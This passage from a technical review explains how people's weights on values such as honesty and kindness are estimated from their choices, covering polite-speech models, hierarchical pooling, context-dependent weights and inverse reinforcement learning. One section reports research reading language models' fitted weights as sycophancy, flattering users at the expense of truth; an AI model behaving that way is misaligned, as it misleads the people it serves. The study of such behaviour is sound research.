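| All three | 97% | – |
| Informational and self-presentational | 96% | −11 |
| Informational and social | 92% | −25 |
| Informational only | 83% | −275 |
| Social and self-presentational | 23% | −864 |
| Self-presentational only | 23% | −874 |
| Social only | 22% | −886 |

The top two models explain nearly the same share of the variation, but the Bayes factor shows that the data are at least 50,000 times more likely under the full model than under the next-best one. The full model is also the only one that reproduces the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". Yoon and colleagues had developed the model on earlier, similar experiments, but they registered this comparison in advance, so they couldn't adjust the model to fit the new answers.

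The simpler models also show, in real data, that leaving out one value can change the estimated weight of another. For the goal of being both informative and kind, the social weight is 0.11 in the full model. It rises to 0.46 in the model without self-presentation, which still explains 92% of the variation. The difference between being kind and looking kind matters in practice because software built to be as kind as its user probably shouldn't inherit the user's wish to look kind.

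The experimenters told participants that the speaker was trying to be kind, so the 0.31 in the table is the social weight of a speaker with that assigned goal. It doesn't measure how much the participants themselves care about kindness, or show when they would adopt that goal unprompted. Yoon and colleagues say they don't try to model how a social situation gives rise to a set of weights. The situations were also imaginary, so no participant had to speak to a real listener.

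The menu of possible answers can also affect the estimated weights. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) used the same scenes but let people and language models answer in their own words. Of 1,248 answers, 527 judged the performance with an adjective, as the menu answers do, and only 35 of those used a negation like "wasn't terrible". Negations were most common when the performance was bad, which agrees with the original finding. But people who write freely have many other ways to be both honest and kind, such as praising one part of a poem, so weights estimated from choices among eight blunt phrases may not hold when speakers have better options.

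### The same model fitted to language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the polite speech model to answers from language models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the scenes and the eight answers, changed the ratings to one to five stars, and dropped the penalty for longer answers because the language models picked from a list. They also asked each language model which phrases were true of which ratings, so that the scores reflected how it used the words.

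The language models received the same three instructions as people: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The estimates shifted in the same general direction in all three companies' models, and much further than people's did. Telling the models to inform produced high informational weights and a sharp rise in φ, while telling them to please produced lower informational weights and a sharp fall in φ. People's informational weight varied only between 0.25 and 0.36. The ranking of the models' informational weights across the three goals resembled the human one, but the patterns for the other two weights did not.

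An instruction that moves a person slightly may move a language model most of the way to one extreme. Zhao and Hawkins found a similar pattern without fitting weights. Where people spread their choices over several answers, language models mostly chose one, even when the researchers varied the speaker's background to encourage diverse answers.

Murthy and colleagues also read the weights as a sign of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users at the expense of the truth. When instructed to make someone feel good, the models had a high self-presentational weight, a low φ, and low weights on both information and the listener's feelings. This would describe a speaker who mostly wants to seem kind. The eight answers are a poor test of this, because a speaker who wants Bob to be happy and one who only wants to look kind will both tell him that his poem was amazing. As with the single comparison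 at the start, different weights can then predict nearly the same choices. Murthy and colleagues warn that the parameters of such a complex model may be hard to estimate reliably. On answers held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, a modest improvement on the 0.06 for parameters drawn at random.

They also followed smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to have a larger lasting effect than the choice of feedback data, but training on data that stresses truthfulness led to a higher informational weight than training on data that stresses harmlessness. This suggests that the weights measure something real.

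### When each person gives only a few answers

Yoon and colleagues could estimate weights for each goal because they combined the answers of 202 people. Estimating one person's weights is harder. A visitor to the Moral Machine typically judges 13 dilemmas, which is too few to determine the 18 feature weights in Kim and colleagues' model. Giving everyone the same weights would solve this problem but ignore the differences between people.

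Kim and colleagues take a middle course known as *hierarchical* modelling. They assume that the weights of the people in a group, such as a country, scatter around a group average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here, wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w_group is the average list, and Σ describes how widely people differ on each feature and which differences go together. The program estimates all of these at once from everyone's answers:

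P(weights, group | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | group) × P(group)

The group therefore acts as a prior for each member, and this prior is itself estimated from the data. Suppose, for simplicity, that people in a group have honesty weights averaging 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One member's few answers give an estimate of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. The combined estimate weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error, giving (100 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.9) / 125 = 0.66. If the person answered many more questions, and their answers still gave 0.9 but with a standard error of 0.05, the combined estimate would move closer to their own answers, to 0.84.

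Σ also lets the program use answers about one feature to estimate a person's weight on another. If people who put a high weight on saving infants usually also put a high weight on saving pregnant women, an answer about infants helps the program estimate a respondent's weight on pregnant women, even if that respondent never saw a pregnant character. In an illustration, Kim and colleagues used 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents to estimate the group's average weights, Σ, and each person's own weights.

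The researchers tested the approach on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn from a sample of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The rival models included one that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person separately. The separate model did not improve with more respondents, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. The hierarchical model kept improving as the group grew, and it was more accurate than both rivals. Some of its advantage therefore came from allowing people to differ, and some from using each person's answers to improve the estimates for others.

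Pooling makes estimates less accurate for unusual people. A respondent whose true honesty weight is 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.66 until there is more evidence. Pooling also gives different estimates to two people who answer identically but come from different countries. Both effects can improve accuracy on average and still be objectionable when a system acts for one particular person. The estimates depend heavily on how people are grouped. Nationality is easy to record, but people from the same country may have different values, and some methods instead group people by the weights themselves.

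### What a weighted sum can't express

All of these models assume that people add up weighted scores, but they can easily accommodate some departures from that assumption. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe the shortcuts people report when deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many, so a sum that counts dependents would misrepresent how they decide. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that such models only have to be linear in the features the designer chooses, which need not be the raw facts. The designer can therefore fix the model by replacing the number of dependents with a score of 1 for any and 0 for none.

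Cousins and colleagues make this repair part of the estimation. In their models, the person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, cutting it off at a threshold or giving less weight to further increases. A fixed rule then combines the edited features and picks an option. The program learns the edits from the person's choices, and the resulting models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models.

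Other habits cannot be captured by any rescoring of the options. Some people tally, which means they count how many considerations favour each option and ignore how strongly each one does.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Reply A beats reply B on honesty and privacy, B beats reply C on honesty and kindness, and C beats A on kindness and privacy. Someone who picks the reply that wins on more of these values therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No weights can reproduce all three preferences, because weighted totals always rank the replies from highest to lowest, possibly with ties.

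Strict priorities are a more serious problem for ethics. Someone may put honesty first and consider kindness only when two replies are equally honest. A weighted sum can imitate this person if scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With weight w on honesty and 1 − w on kindness, the sum must favor a reply that is 0.1 more honest even if it is a full point less kind. So 0.1w must exceed 1 − w, which requires w above 0.909. With steps of 0.01, w must be above 0.990. If scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no weight below 1 is enough, and with a weight of 1, kindness can't break ties.

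Even where the imitation works in theory, the softmax makes its predictions inaccurate. With an honesty weight of 0.95 and a sharpness of 5, the model predicts that this person will choose the more honest reply in that close case 56% of the time, when in fact they always choose it. Raising the sharpness to 100 brings the prediction to about 99%, but the model then assumes that the person almost never makes a mistake in any other decision either.

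People who follow strict priorities only some of the time distort the estimates in a less visible way. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who weighed five features normally in clear cases but, when torn or indifferent, chose by the most important feature that clearly favoured one side. A program that assumed ordinary weighing overstated the top weight in 38 of 40 runs, and by 0.13 on average. Decisions based on the estimated weights lost about 1% of the value at stake on average and 17% in the worst case. Weights this far off may be acceptable for making routine choices, but not for describing what someone cares about.

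Forcing people to choose is one reason the weights are hard to estimate. In further simulations, Flanigan and Si let simulated people answer that they couldn't decide, and had the program learn from those answers. With a moderate amount of indecision, the errors in the five weights added up to less than 0.05 after about 25 questions. A program that got only forced choices still had a total error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those choices followed its assumptions exactly. Indecision is informative because it shows that the competing considerations are nearly balanced, or that none of them matters much. Real people, however, might say they can't decide just to save themselves the effort.

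An absolute limit is a strict priority with a veto, such as a doctor's refusal ever to reveal a patient's secret. Designers who know about the limit can remove the forbidden options and estimate weights from choices among the rest. Discovering a limit from the record is harder. A doctor who kept every secret in 200 cases may have an absolute rule or a very high privacy weight. The two would lead to different choices only when more is at stake than in any of those cases, for example if someone would die if the doctor stayed silent. If the record contains no such case, the estimated weight is a guess in the situation where it matters most.

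Some priorities can't show up in individual choices. Suppose that on two occasions a scarce good must go to either Ana or Ben, and someone mainly wants them to get one each. If we ask this person only about the first occasion, equality favours whichever of the two won't get the second good. The person isn't told who that is, so equality gives no reason to choose either one. If Ana is a relative, even a slight preference for family will then settle every answer. The program therefore puts all the weight on family and gives Ana both goods. Flanigan and Si calculate that for a person like this, with 90% of the weight on equality, the learned rule loses 0.85 on a scale where the worst possible rule loses 0.90.

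Flanigan and Si prove that no number of questions about single cases would reveal the weight on equality. The same is true for a teacher whose top priority is being equally frank with every pupil, if each question concerns only one pupil. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about such priorities and having them judge whole patterns of decisions as well as single cases.

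## Letting the weights change with context

The estimates so far came from choices in a single setting. Real records of choices usually cover several settings, and a program that ignores the differences between them can reach the opposite of the right conclusion.

Suppose we have 100 replies each from Clara and David, and each reply is either frank or gentle, as in the earlier example. Clara volunteers at a hospital, so most of her listeners are ill. David spends most of his time in an office.

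| Frank replies | At work | At a sickbed | All replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clara | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| David | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Clara is franker than David in both places, but David looks much franker overall because he has more conversations in the place where both are frank. The weights reverse too. With a sharpness of 5, the separate percentages give Clara honesty weights of 0.94 at work and 0.33 at a sickbed, and give David 0.78 and 0.22. The combined percentages give Clara 0.44 and David 0.65. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and collecting more replies in the same proportions wouldn't remove it.

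Splitting a record can also mislead. For example, estimating weights separately for listeners who cried and listeners who didn't would distort the weights if the frank reply caused the crying. The context should include only things that were already settled when the person chose.

Researchers can take context into account in four main ways. They can estimate separate weights for each context, compute the weights from features of the context, keep the weights fixed and let context change the value scores, or have a program identify the contexts from the data.

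### Separate weights for each context

The simplest design is to divide the recorded decisions by context and estimate the weights separately for each one. Yoon and colleagues did this in their politeness study, treating the speaker's three possible goals as the contexts. Murthy and colleagues also compared language models that were allowed different amounts of reasoning before answering. The models that reasoned gave more weight to information than to the listener's feelings.

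This design needs no theory of how contexts are related, and anyone can read the result. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the listener is ill or a stranger, define 1,024 contexts. At 100 answers per context, one person would have to give more than 100,000 answers.

Each context also needs more than one kind of comparison. Otherwise, when people's choices follow their weights less consistently, it can look as if the weights themselves have changed. Someone who gives the frank reply 73% of the time normally but 55% when rushed may care less about honesty when rushed, or may just be choosing less carefully.

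The hierarchical method that Kim and colleagues used for people with few answers can also help when a context has few answers. It would pull the estimate for that context towards the person's average across contexts.

Sometimes there is no good reason to fit separate weights to different contexts. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, describe software that learns weights from decisions and lets the user choose whether those weights depend on context. In a trolley survey, Hammond and Belle asked people what they would do with different characters on the two tracks, such as a best friend or five strangers. They fitted one set of weights to all 30 arrangements because they saw no reason why the value someone puts on a friend's life should depend on which track the friend is on.

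Hammond and Belle did let the weights vary with context in another dataset, from a game in which over 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. The learned weights closely matched how often each outcome had occurred, and the best rating for quality got only the third-highest weight. They suspect that the strategies players reported had little to do with their results. If so, the players' decisions were weak evidence of what they wanted, and no choice of contexts would have fixed that.

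### Weights computed from features of the context

A formula that turns features of the context into weights needs far less data than a separate estimate for each context. Suppose someone gives honesty a weight of 0.7 when the listener is healthy, 0.3 when the listener is ill, and 0.9 when the listener is healthy and has to make a decision that depends on the answer. If the record contains no ill listener with such a decision to make, separate estimation would give no weight for that case.

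The formula can fill the gap if we assume that each feature shifts the log-odds of the weight, ln(w / (1 − w)), by a fixed amount. The log-odds are 0.85 for the healthy listener. Illness lowers them by 1.69 and a pending decision raises them by 1.35, so they are about 0.5 when both apply, which gives an honesty weight of 0.62. With ten features, this formula has 11 numbers to estimate instead of 1,024. But it assumes that a pending decision matters as much for ill listeners as for healthy ones, and we can check that only by testing the formula in contexts absent from the data.

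Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose an architecture of this kind, with two parts. One part takes the features of an option, such as a route's length and average speed, and estimates its value scores. Everyone in a society shares this part. The other part belongs to one person. It takes the features of the context, such as whether the trip is for business or leisure, and produces that person's weights. The weighted score combines the two:

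A(c, e) = W(ψ(c)) · G(φ(e))

This is the formula from the start, except that the program now computes the weights W from the context's features, ψ(c), and the scores G from the option's features, φ(e).

The scores again come from experts' comparisons and the weights from each person's choices, but the record now includes the context of each choice. An answer can be a preference for either option, indifference, or a degree of preference in between.

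A *loss* measures how badly a model's predictions fit the answers. The architecture has one loss for the experts' answers and another for each person's, and nests them. The program must find the weights that best fit people's choices, but it may use only value scores that fit the experts' answers as well as possible. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating this with a single sum:

total loss = (sum of the losses on people's choices) + λ × (loss on the experts' answers)

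The number λ sets how much the experts' answers count. If λ is small, the program can improve its fit to people's choices by changing what the values mean. For example, it could fit a run of blunt replies by raising their kindness scores, even though the people who gave those replies were putting honesty first. A large λ heavily penalizes such changes, so the program has to fit the replies by adjusting the weights.

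A model this flexible can learn differences in weights that don't exist. If time of day is one of the features, it might give a person one set of weights at 9:00 and another at 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this unreasonable for a human being and suggest limiting the number of contexts that can have different weights, for instance by clustering similar contexts or learning explicit rules.

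That limit reduces the number of sudden changes but doesn't rule out one at 9:01. A rule that separates early morning from the rest of the day needs a boundary, and the weights will jump there. But a person can at least read such a rule and object to it. Readable rules would also help with decisions like app permissions, where people's answers depend on context.

The paper proposes this design but does not test it. Its planned test uses route choices, which are very different from choices involving honesty and kindness. In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still listed context-dependent weights as future work, including whether a program can infer where one context ends and another begins.

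### Fixed weights and features that matter more or less

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that what people care about often stays the same while context changes how much a particular feature matters. In their example, a kitchen robot can pass right over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one. The owner cares equally about safety in both cases, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

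Their method gives each feature a *calibrated* version. For example, the original feature might be the distance from the stove, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated feature takes that distance and everything else the robot knows about the scene, and returns a new number from 0 to 1. When the stove is off, it should return the same number for every distance. The method then applies fixed weights to the calibrated features, which take the place of value scores.

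Ordinary choices can't always separate a change in a feature from a change in its weight, so Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use *contextual feature queries*. In each query, a person sees two scenes and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given the context. For distance from a laptop, someone might choose a scene with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the keyboard. If the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both scenes, the person can answer that the two are equal.

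Training has two steps:

1. For each feature that depends on context, the program collects answers to these queries and fits a small neural network to them. It uses the two-option choice formula, with calibrated features in place of weighted scores. Answers of "equal" count ten times as much as the others in the loss, because they show where context makes a feature irrelevant.
2. The program then freezes the calibrated features and asks which of two scenes the person prefers overall. It estimates the weights from those answers.

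The designer doesn't have to specify which parts of the scene are context. In the simulations, 23 numbers describe each scene, and the program has to learn that, for example, how full the cup is affects how far the cup should be from the laptop.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Simulated people answered the queries according to known weights and calibrated features. The rival methods learned only from overall preferences, in up to 50 tasks, and had to learn the effects of context from those same preferences. Every method first got 100 queries when one feature depended on context, or 300 when all three did. The researchers then gave each method a few preference queries about a new task and measured how often it ranked pairs of scenes correctly.

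Calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. With 5 to 10 queries, their largest advantage was 15 percentage points (80.2% against 65.3%), in a task where only the stove feature depended on context. When all three features depended on context, the advantage was 4 to 10 points.

The tenfold reduction in preference queries doesn't count the initial queries. If one method needs 5 preference queries and another needs 50, but both first need 100 other queries, the totals are 105 and 150. The reduction becomes large only if the same calibrated features are reused for many tasks, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues intend. The simulated people were also designed to have fixed weights and context-dependent features, so the results show that the method works when its assumption is true, but not whether the assumption is true of real people.

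A study with 12 people tested the first step. Each person wrote down how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a human, and how the stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it. They answered 100 queries about each, which took around ten minutes. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature from 4 to 28 on how well each captured their preference. The uncalibrated feature averaged 12.3. Versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 queries averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so the second 50 queries added little.

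People also disagreed about the effect of context. Half the participants wanted sharper utensils kept further away. The others had more specific preferences, such as letting spoons and spatulas go anywhere but keeping forks and knives out of a certain range. One participant wanted the robot to stay outside a circle around the stove, whatever was happening inside it. This suggests that a single set of calibrated features for everyone would misrepresent many people. The study didn't estimate anyone's weights, so it doesn't show whether they stay fixed.

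### Why a doctor softens a prognosis

Heat clearly changes how much distance contributes to safety, but an ethical context may instead change how much a value counts. For example, a doctor might be blunt with colleagues 73% of the time and with patients 27% of the time. Honesty may count for less when she talks to patients, or a blunt statement may inform a patient less than it informs a colleague, because someone in shock takes in little after the first sentence.

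Both explanations fit the numbers. If the value scores are the same as in the earlier example, her honesty weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If her weights stay the same, the honesty score of the blunt statement only has to fall from 0.9 to about 0.33. Its weighted score is then 0.32, while the gentle statement's is still 0.52, so she is blunt 27% of the time. In this second explanation, honesty means leaving the patient with a true picture. Yoon and colleagues define informational utility similarly, by what the listener believes after hearing the words.

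A new option can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the doctor can also write the prognosis in a letter, which the patient can reread at home. The letter hurts as much as the blunt statement, but it informs the patient as well as the blunt statement would inform a colleague, so it scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.3 on kindness. The doctor will choose the letter over the gentle statement 27% of the time if honesty counts for less with patients, and 73% of the time if her weights haven't changed.

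We could also use a contextual feature query, asking her whether a blunt statement serves honesty equally well with a calm colleague and with a shocked patient. If she says it does, the difference must come from something else, most likely her weights. However, people may find it hard to separate how honest a statement is from how much honesty matters in that context. A doctor who has come to care less about honesty at the bedside may tell herself that bluntness isn't really honest there.

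A third explanation is that bluntness hurts a patient more, but this can't be the full explanation if scores must stay between 0 and 1. As in the earlier sickbed example, even the most extreme kindness scores leave the blunt statement slightly ahead, so she would still choose it 56% of the time.

*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) examines a similar problem across cultures. People from two cultures may interpret the same phrase differently because its words mean different things to them, or because they expect speakers to balance informativeness, kindness and brevity differently. The paper's model has separate parameters for these two causes and takes its kindness scores from people's ratings.

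Fixed weights fit some ethical choices well. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a traveller who usually looks for good-value hotels but puts sustainability first on one trip, because the weather will be good and she will spend very little time in the hotel. The paper treats this as a change in the weight she gives to two kinds of moral argument, but it is simpler to say that the hotel matters less on this trip, which is consistent with fixed weights.

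A model with fixed weights fits other choices badly. A nurse may be frank with her patients and gentle with her own mother, who has the same illness and would understand the news just as well. Frank words would inform her mother and her patients equally, and may hurt them equally. The difference is her relationship to the listener, and perhaps what she owes them. A model with fixed weights could explain her behaviour only with a made-up difference in the scores. Models of ethical choices therefore probably need to let both weights and scores vary, with separate data on the scores.

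### Contexts discovered from the data

The designs so far mostly rely on a designer to describe the context. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) instead presents COMETH, a program that discovers contexts from people's moral judgements. COMETH groups situations in which people judged the same kind of act similarly, then looks for features that the situations in each group share.

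They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. Each of the 101 participants, mostly Spanish and French, judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 18% blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. COMETH processes the scenario in three stages:

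1. A language model reduces the text to its main act, "shoots stranger", and a clustering program puts it with similar acts.
2. The program compares the three percentages with those of the existing groups for that act. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the closest group is within 0.12, the scenario joins it, and otherwise it starts a new group. Groups that become very similar merge. The farmer joins a group with averages of 8% blame, 33% neutral and 59% support, at a divergence of about 0.06.
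3. A language model lists features that set each group apart, such as "rural barn" and "late at night", and marks whether each scenario has them. The program learns a weight for each feature and uses the marks to predict which group a scenario belongs to. The farmer's group gets the highest score, 1.02, and the runner-up gets 0.74. The predicted judgement is "support", which matches the majority.

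A softmax turns those scores into probabilities of about 38% and 28%, which are fairly close. The language model also wrongly marked "armed attacker" as present, though the scenario mentions only a stranger walking toward a barn. Morlat and colleagues present readable features as a main advantage of COMETH, but here the features would give a reader a false explanation of a correct prediction.

In the headline result, COMETH matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios, while language models that answered directly matched it in about 30%. The 30% is suspiciously low, since random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. It is low largely because about 14% of replies weren't one of the permitted answers, and the headline figure counts these as wrong moral judgements. The detailed results for direct prompting average about 44%, but they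 seem to count the unusable replies as matches. With one prompt, for example, Llama 8B has a 98% match on euthanasia even though 94% of its replies were unusable. Subtracting the unusable replies from the 44% gives the 30%.

Qwen 80B gives a cleaner comparison because it always replied in the right format. These are its average matches with the majority across prompts:

| Act | Direct prompting | COMETH |
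| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

The improvement is 14 points on average, well short of a doubling. COMETH did much better on euthanasia, killing and stealing, and worse on the other three acts. It did about as well as guessing on both kinds of lying.

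Even this comparison favours COMETH, because it learned from the survey answers and the directly prompted models saw none of them. A fairer test would first show those models some scenarios with their survey answers. COMETH learned the feature weights with two scenarios held out each time, but the language model appears to have produced the features from groups that included the held-out scenarios.

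These figures understate how well the grouping itself works. When Morlat and colleagues assigned scenarios to groups using the human judgements, the group's most common judgement matched the scenario's in about 90% of cases. Most of the errors therefore come from choosing the wrong group based on a scenario's description. K-means, a standard clustering method, matched about as well with half as many groups, but Morlat and colleagues prefer their own groups because they are more stable and make finer distinctions. K-means often grouped acts that 40% of people condemned with acts that 80% condemned.

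COMETH doesn't estimate ethical weights. Its participants judged what other people had done, and Morlat and colleagues say explicitly that they studied moral judgement rather than decision-making. The two can differ, since someone may forgive a stranger for a lie they would never tell, or condemn a theft they would commit. The groups of contexts also combine different people's views, so an even split between blame and support could mean that everyone finds the context ambiguous or that two camps are each certain. To estimate one person's weights with this design, a researcher would have to group contexts by that person's own choices, which again takes a lot of data.

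### Weights that differ from option to option

When researchers let weights depend on context, they normally give all the options on one occasion the same weights. If those weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, this guarantees the *weak Pareto principle*, which says that an option that is better than another on every value must also rank higher overall. Szabo and Modgil show that the guarantee can fail if context changes the weights separately for each option.

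Their weights apply to ethical theories rather than values, and represent the support for or confidence in each theory. They argue that this confidence should depend on context, because some theories work badly in some situations. Predicting consequences takes time and information that may not be available. Rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw, such as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

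They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people later, and the right contains an unconscious patient. Two theories rate the options. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each act. Two-level utilitarianism follows a rule if it has one and calculates consequences otherwise. The rule here is to save lives where possible. Both theories rate the left room higher, and their starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

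The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of every calculated rating by 0.1. Only the rule-based rating of the right room keeps its full weight. They then rescale the weights for each room to sum to 1.

| Theory | Left room: weight | Left room: rating | Right room: weight | Right room: rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
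| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left. With the original weights for both rooms, the right room's total would have been only 1.2. It wins because the theory that gives higher ratings now has most of the weight for that room. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of methods for adjusting and combining weights.

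They don't think this is a problem. They call it a variation on Simpson's paradox and compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall. Within individual departments, women generally did as well or better, but they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains how the reversal happens but doesn't justify it. For Clara and David, we trusted the separate figures over the combined ones, and here the separate theories agree on the left room.

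A better defence is that both theories prefer the left room because of the same unreliable prediction about the blockade, so their agreement is only weak evidence for that choice. But the formula doesn't capture this, because it shrinks both weights for the left room by the same factor and then rescales them back to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the prediction were reliable.

Changing the ratings instead of the weights would avoid the problem. If we multiply each unreliable rating by 0.1, treating 0 as neutral, the left room's ratings become 0.1 and 0.4, while the right room's remain 0 and 3. With the original weights, the totals are 0.22 and 1.2. The robot still goes to the right room, but two-level utilitarianism now rates that room higher, so the decision no longer goes against every theory.

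## Learning from sequences of actions

Each decision discussed so far was separate from the others, but many decisions change the choices a person faces later. Someone who looks ahead will take this into account, so an observer who ignores it will misread their values.

Suppose a doctor has the same weights as the person at the sickbed, 0.3 for honesty and 0.7 for kindness, and a sharpness of 5. If she saw each patient only once, she would be frank in about 27% of cases. If she and a patient will meet again, being frank at the first meeting lets them spend the second planning treatment. After a gentle first meeting, she has to either admit the truth, which now hurts the patient more, or keep reassuring them.

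| Course of action | Honesty score | Kindness score | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank, then plan together | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 1.31 |
| Gentle, then admit the truth | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.02 |
| Gentle, then keep reassuring | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 1.16 |

With these totals, the softmax makes her frank at the first meeting about 59% of the time, though her weights haven't changed. An observer who treated the first meetings as single choices would estimate an honesty weight of 0.57 and conclude that she cares more about honesty than kindness.

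### Markov decision processes

The standard description of such a situation is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each action in each state. The reward is usually a single number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one number per value, which for the doctor would give

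R(s, a) = (R_honesty(s, a), R_kindness(s, a))

The person's weights combine this list into one weighted reward, W · R(s, a), and these rewards add up over successive steps. A whole course of action can therefore be treated like any other option, with the sums in the table as its value scores.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. If the doctor promised last week to tell the patient everything, but the state doesn't include the promise, she has no reason in the model to keep it. Similarly, the model can represent a teacher who wants to be equally frank with every pupil only if the state includes how frank she has been so far.

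### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The doctor has three possible courses of action. Someone who chooses among seven actions 50 times in a row has more than 10^42, so a program can't list them all. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gets around this by working one step at a time. "Maximum entropy" refers to the justification of the softmax as the most random behaviour that fits the facts. The method has four steps:

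1. Guess the weights.
2. Compute the behaviour they imply, starting from the last step and working backwards. The worth of an action, Q, is its own weighted reward plus the worth of the states it may lead to. The worth of a state, V, is a smoothed version of the best Q available there:

   Q(s, a) = W · R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

   V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

   The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available actions. A softmax of the Qs then gives the probability of each action.
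3. Work forwards from the starting state to find how often a person with these weights would take each action in each state.
4. Compare these frequencies with the record, and adjust each weight:

   new weight = old weight + step size × (recorded total score on that value − predicted total score)

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the totals agree, which is the same condition as for single choices.

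Suppose the record covers 100 of the doctor's patients. She was frank at once with 59, was gentle at first with 14 and later admitted the truth to them, and kept reassuring the other 27. To keep the example short, assume the observer knows that her sharpness is 5 and that her weights sum to 1.

| Guessed honesty weight | Frank at once | Gentle, then admits the truth | Gentle, then keeps reassuring |
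| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.305 | 59 | 14 | 27 |

The first guess predicts an average of 1.63 points of honesty and 1.10 of kindness per patient, but the recorded averages are 1.41 and 1.15, so the program lowers the honesty weight and raises the kindness weight. It stops at about 0.305, close to the true weight of 0.3. With 100 patients, the standard error is about 0.03.

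### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can take seven actions, such as evacuating people, containing the fire, preparing equipment and finding out more about the building. The simulation has 1,200 states, which differ in features such as the intensity of the fire and the firefighter's health.

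The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk. In a fire of intensity 3 in an unfamiliar building, evacuating people scores 1 on proximity and 0.4 on professionalism, while containing the fire scores 0.2 on proximity and 0.8 on professionalism. The order of actions matters because evacuating people from such a fire without equipment injures the firefighter, and any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values.

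One scoring rule seems to be a mistake, because it makes evacuation slightly less professional when the firefighter knows the building well, while the paper describes the opposite. This doesn't affect the test, since the program only has to recover whatever rules the simulation uses. In a real application, a mistake like this would change what the professionalism weight means.

The other simulation uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 segments. At each junction, a driver picks the next segment. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the simulation measures by fuel use, discomfort and travel time. Faster roads are less comfortable.

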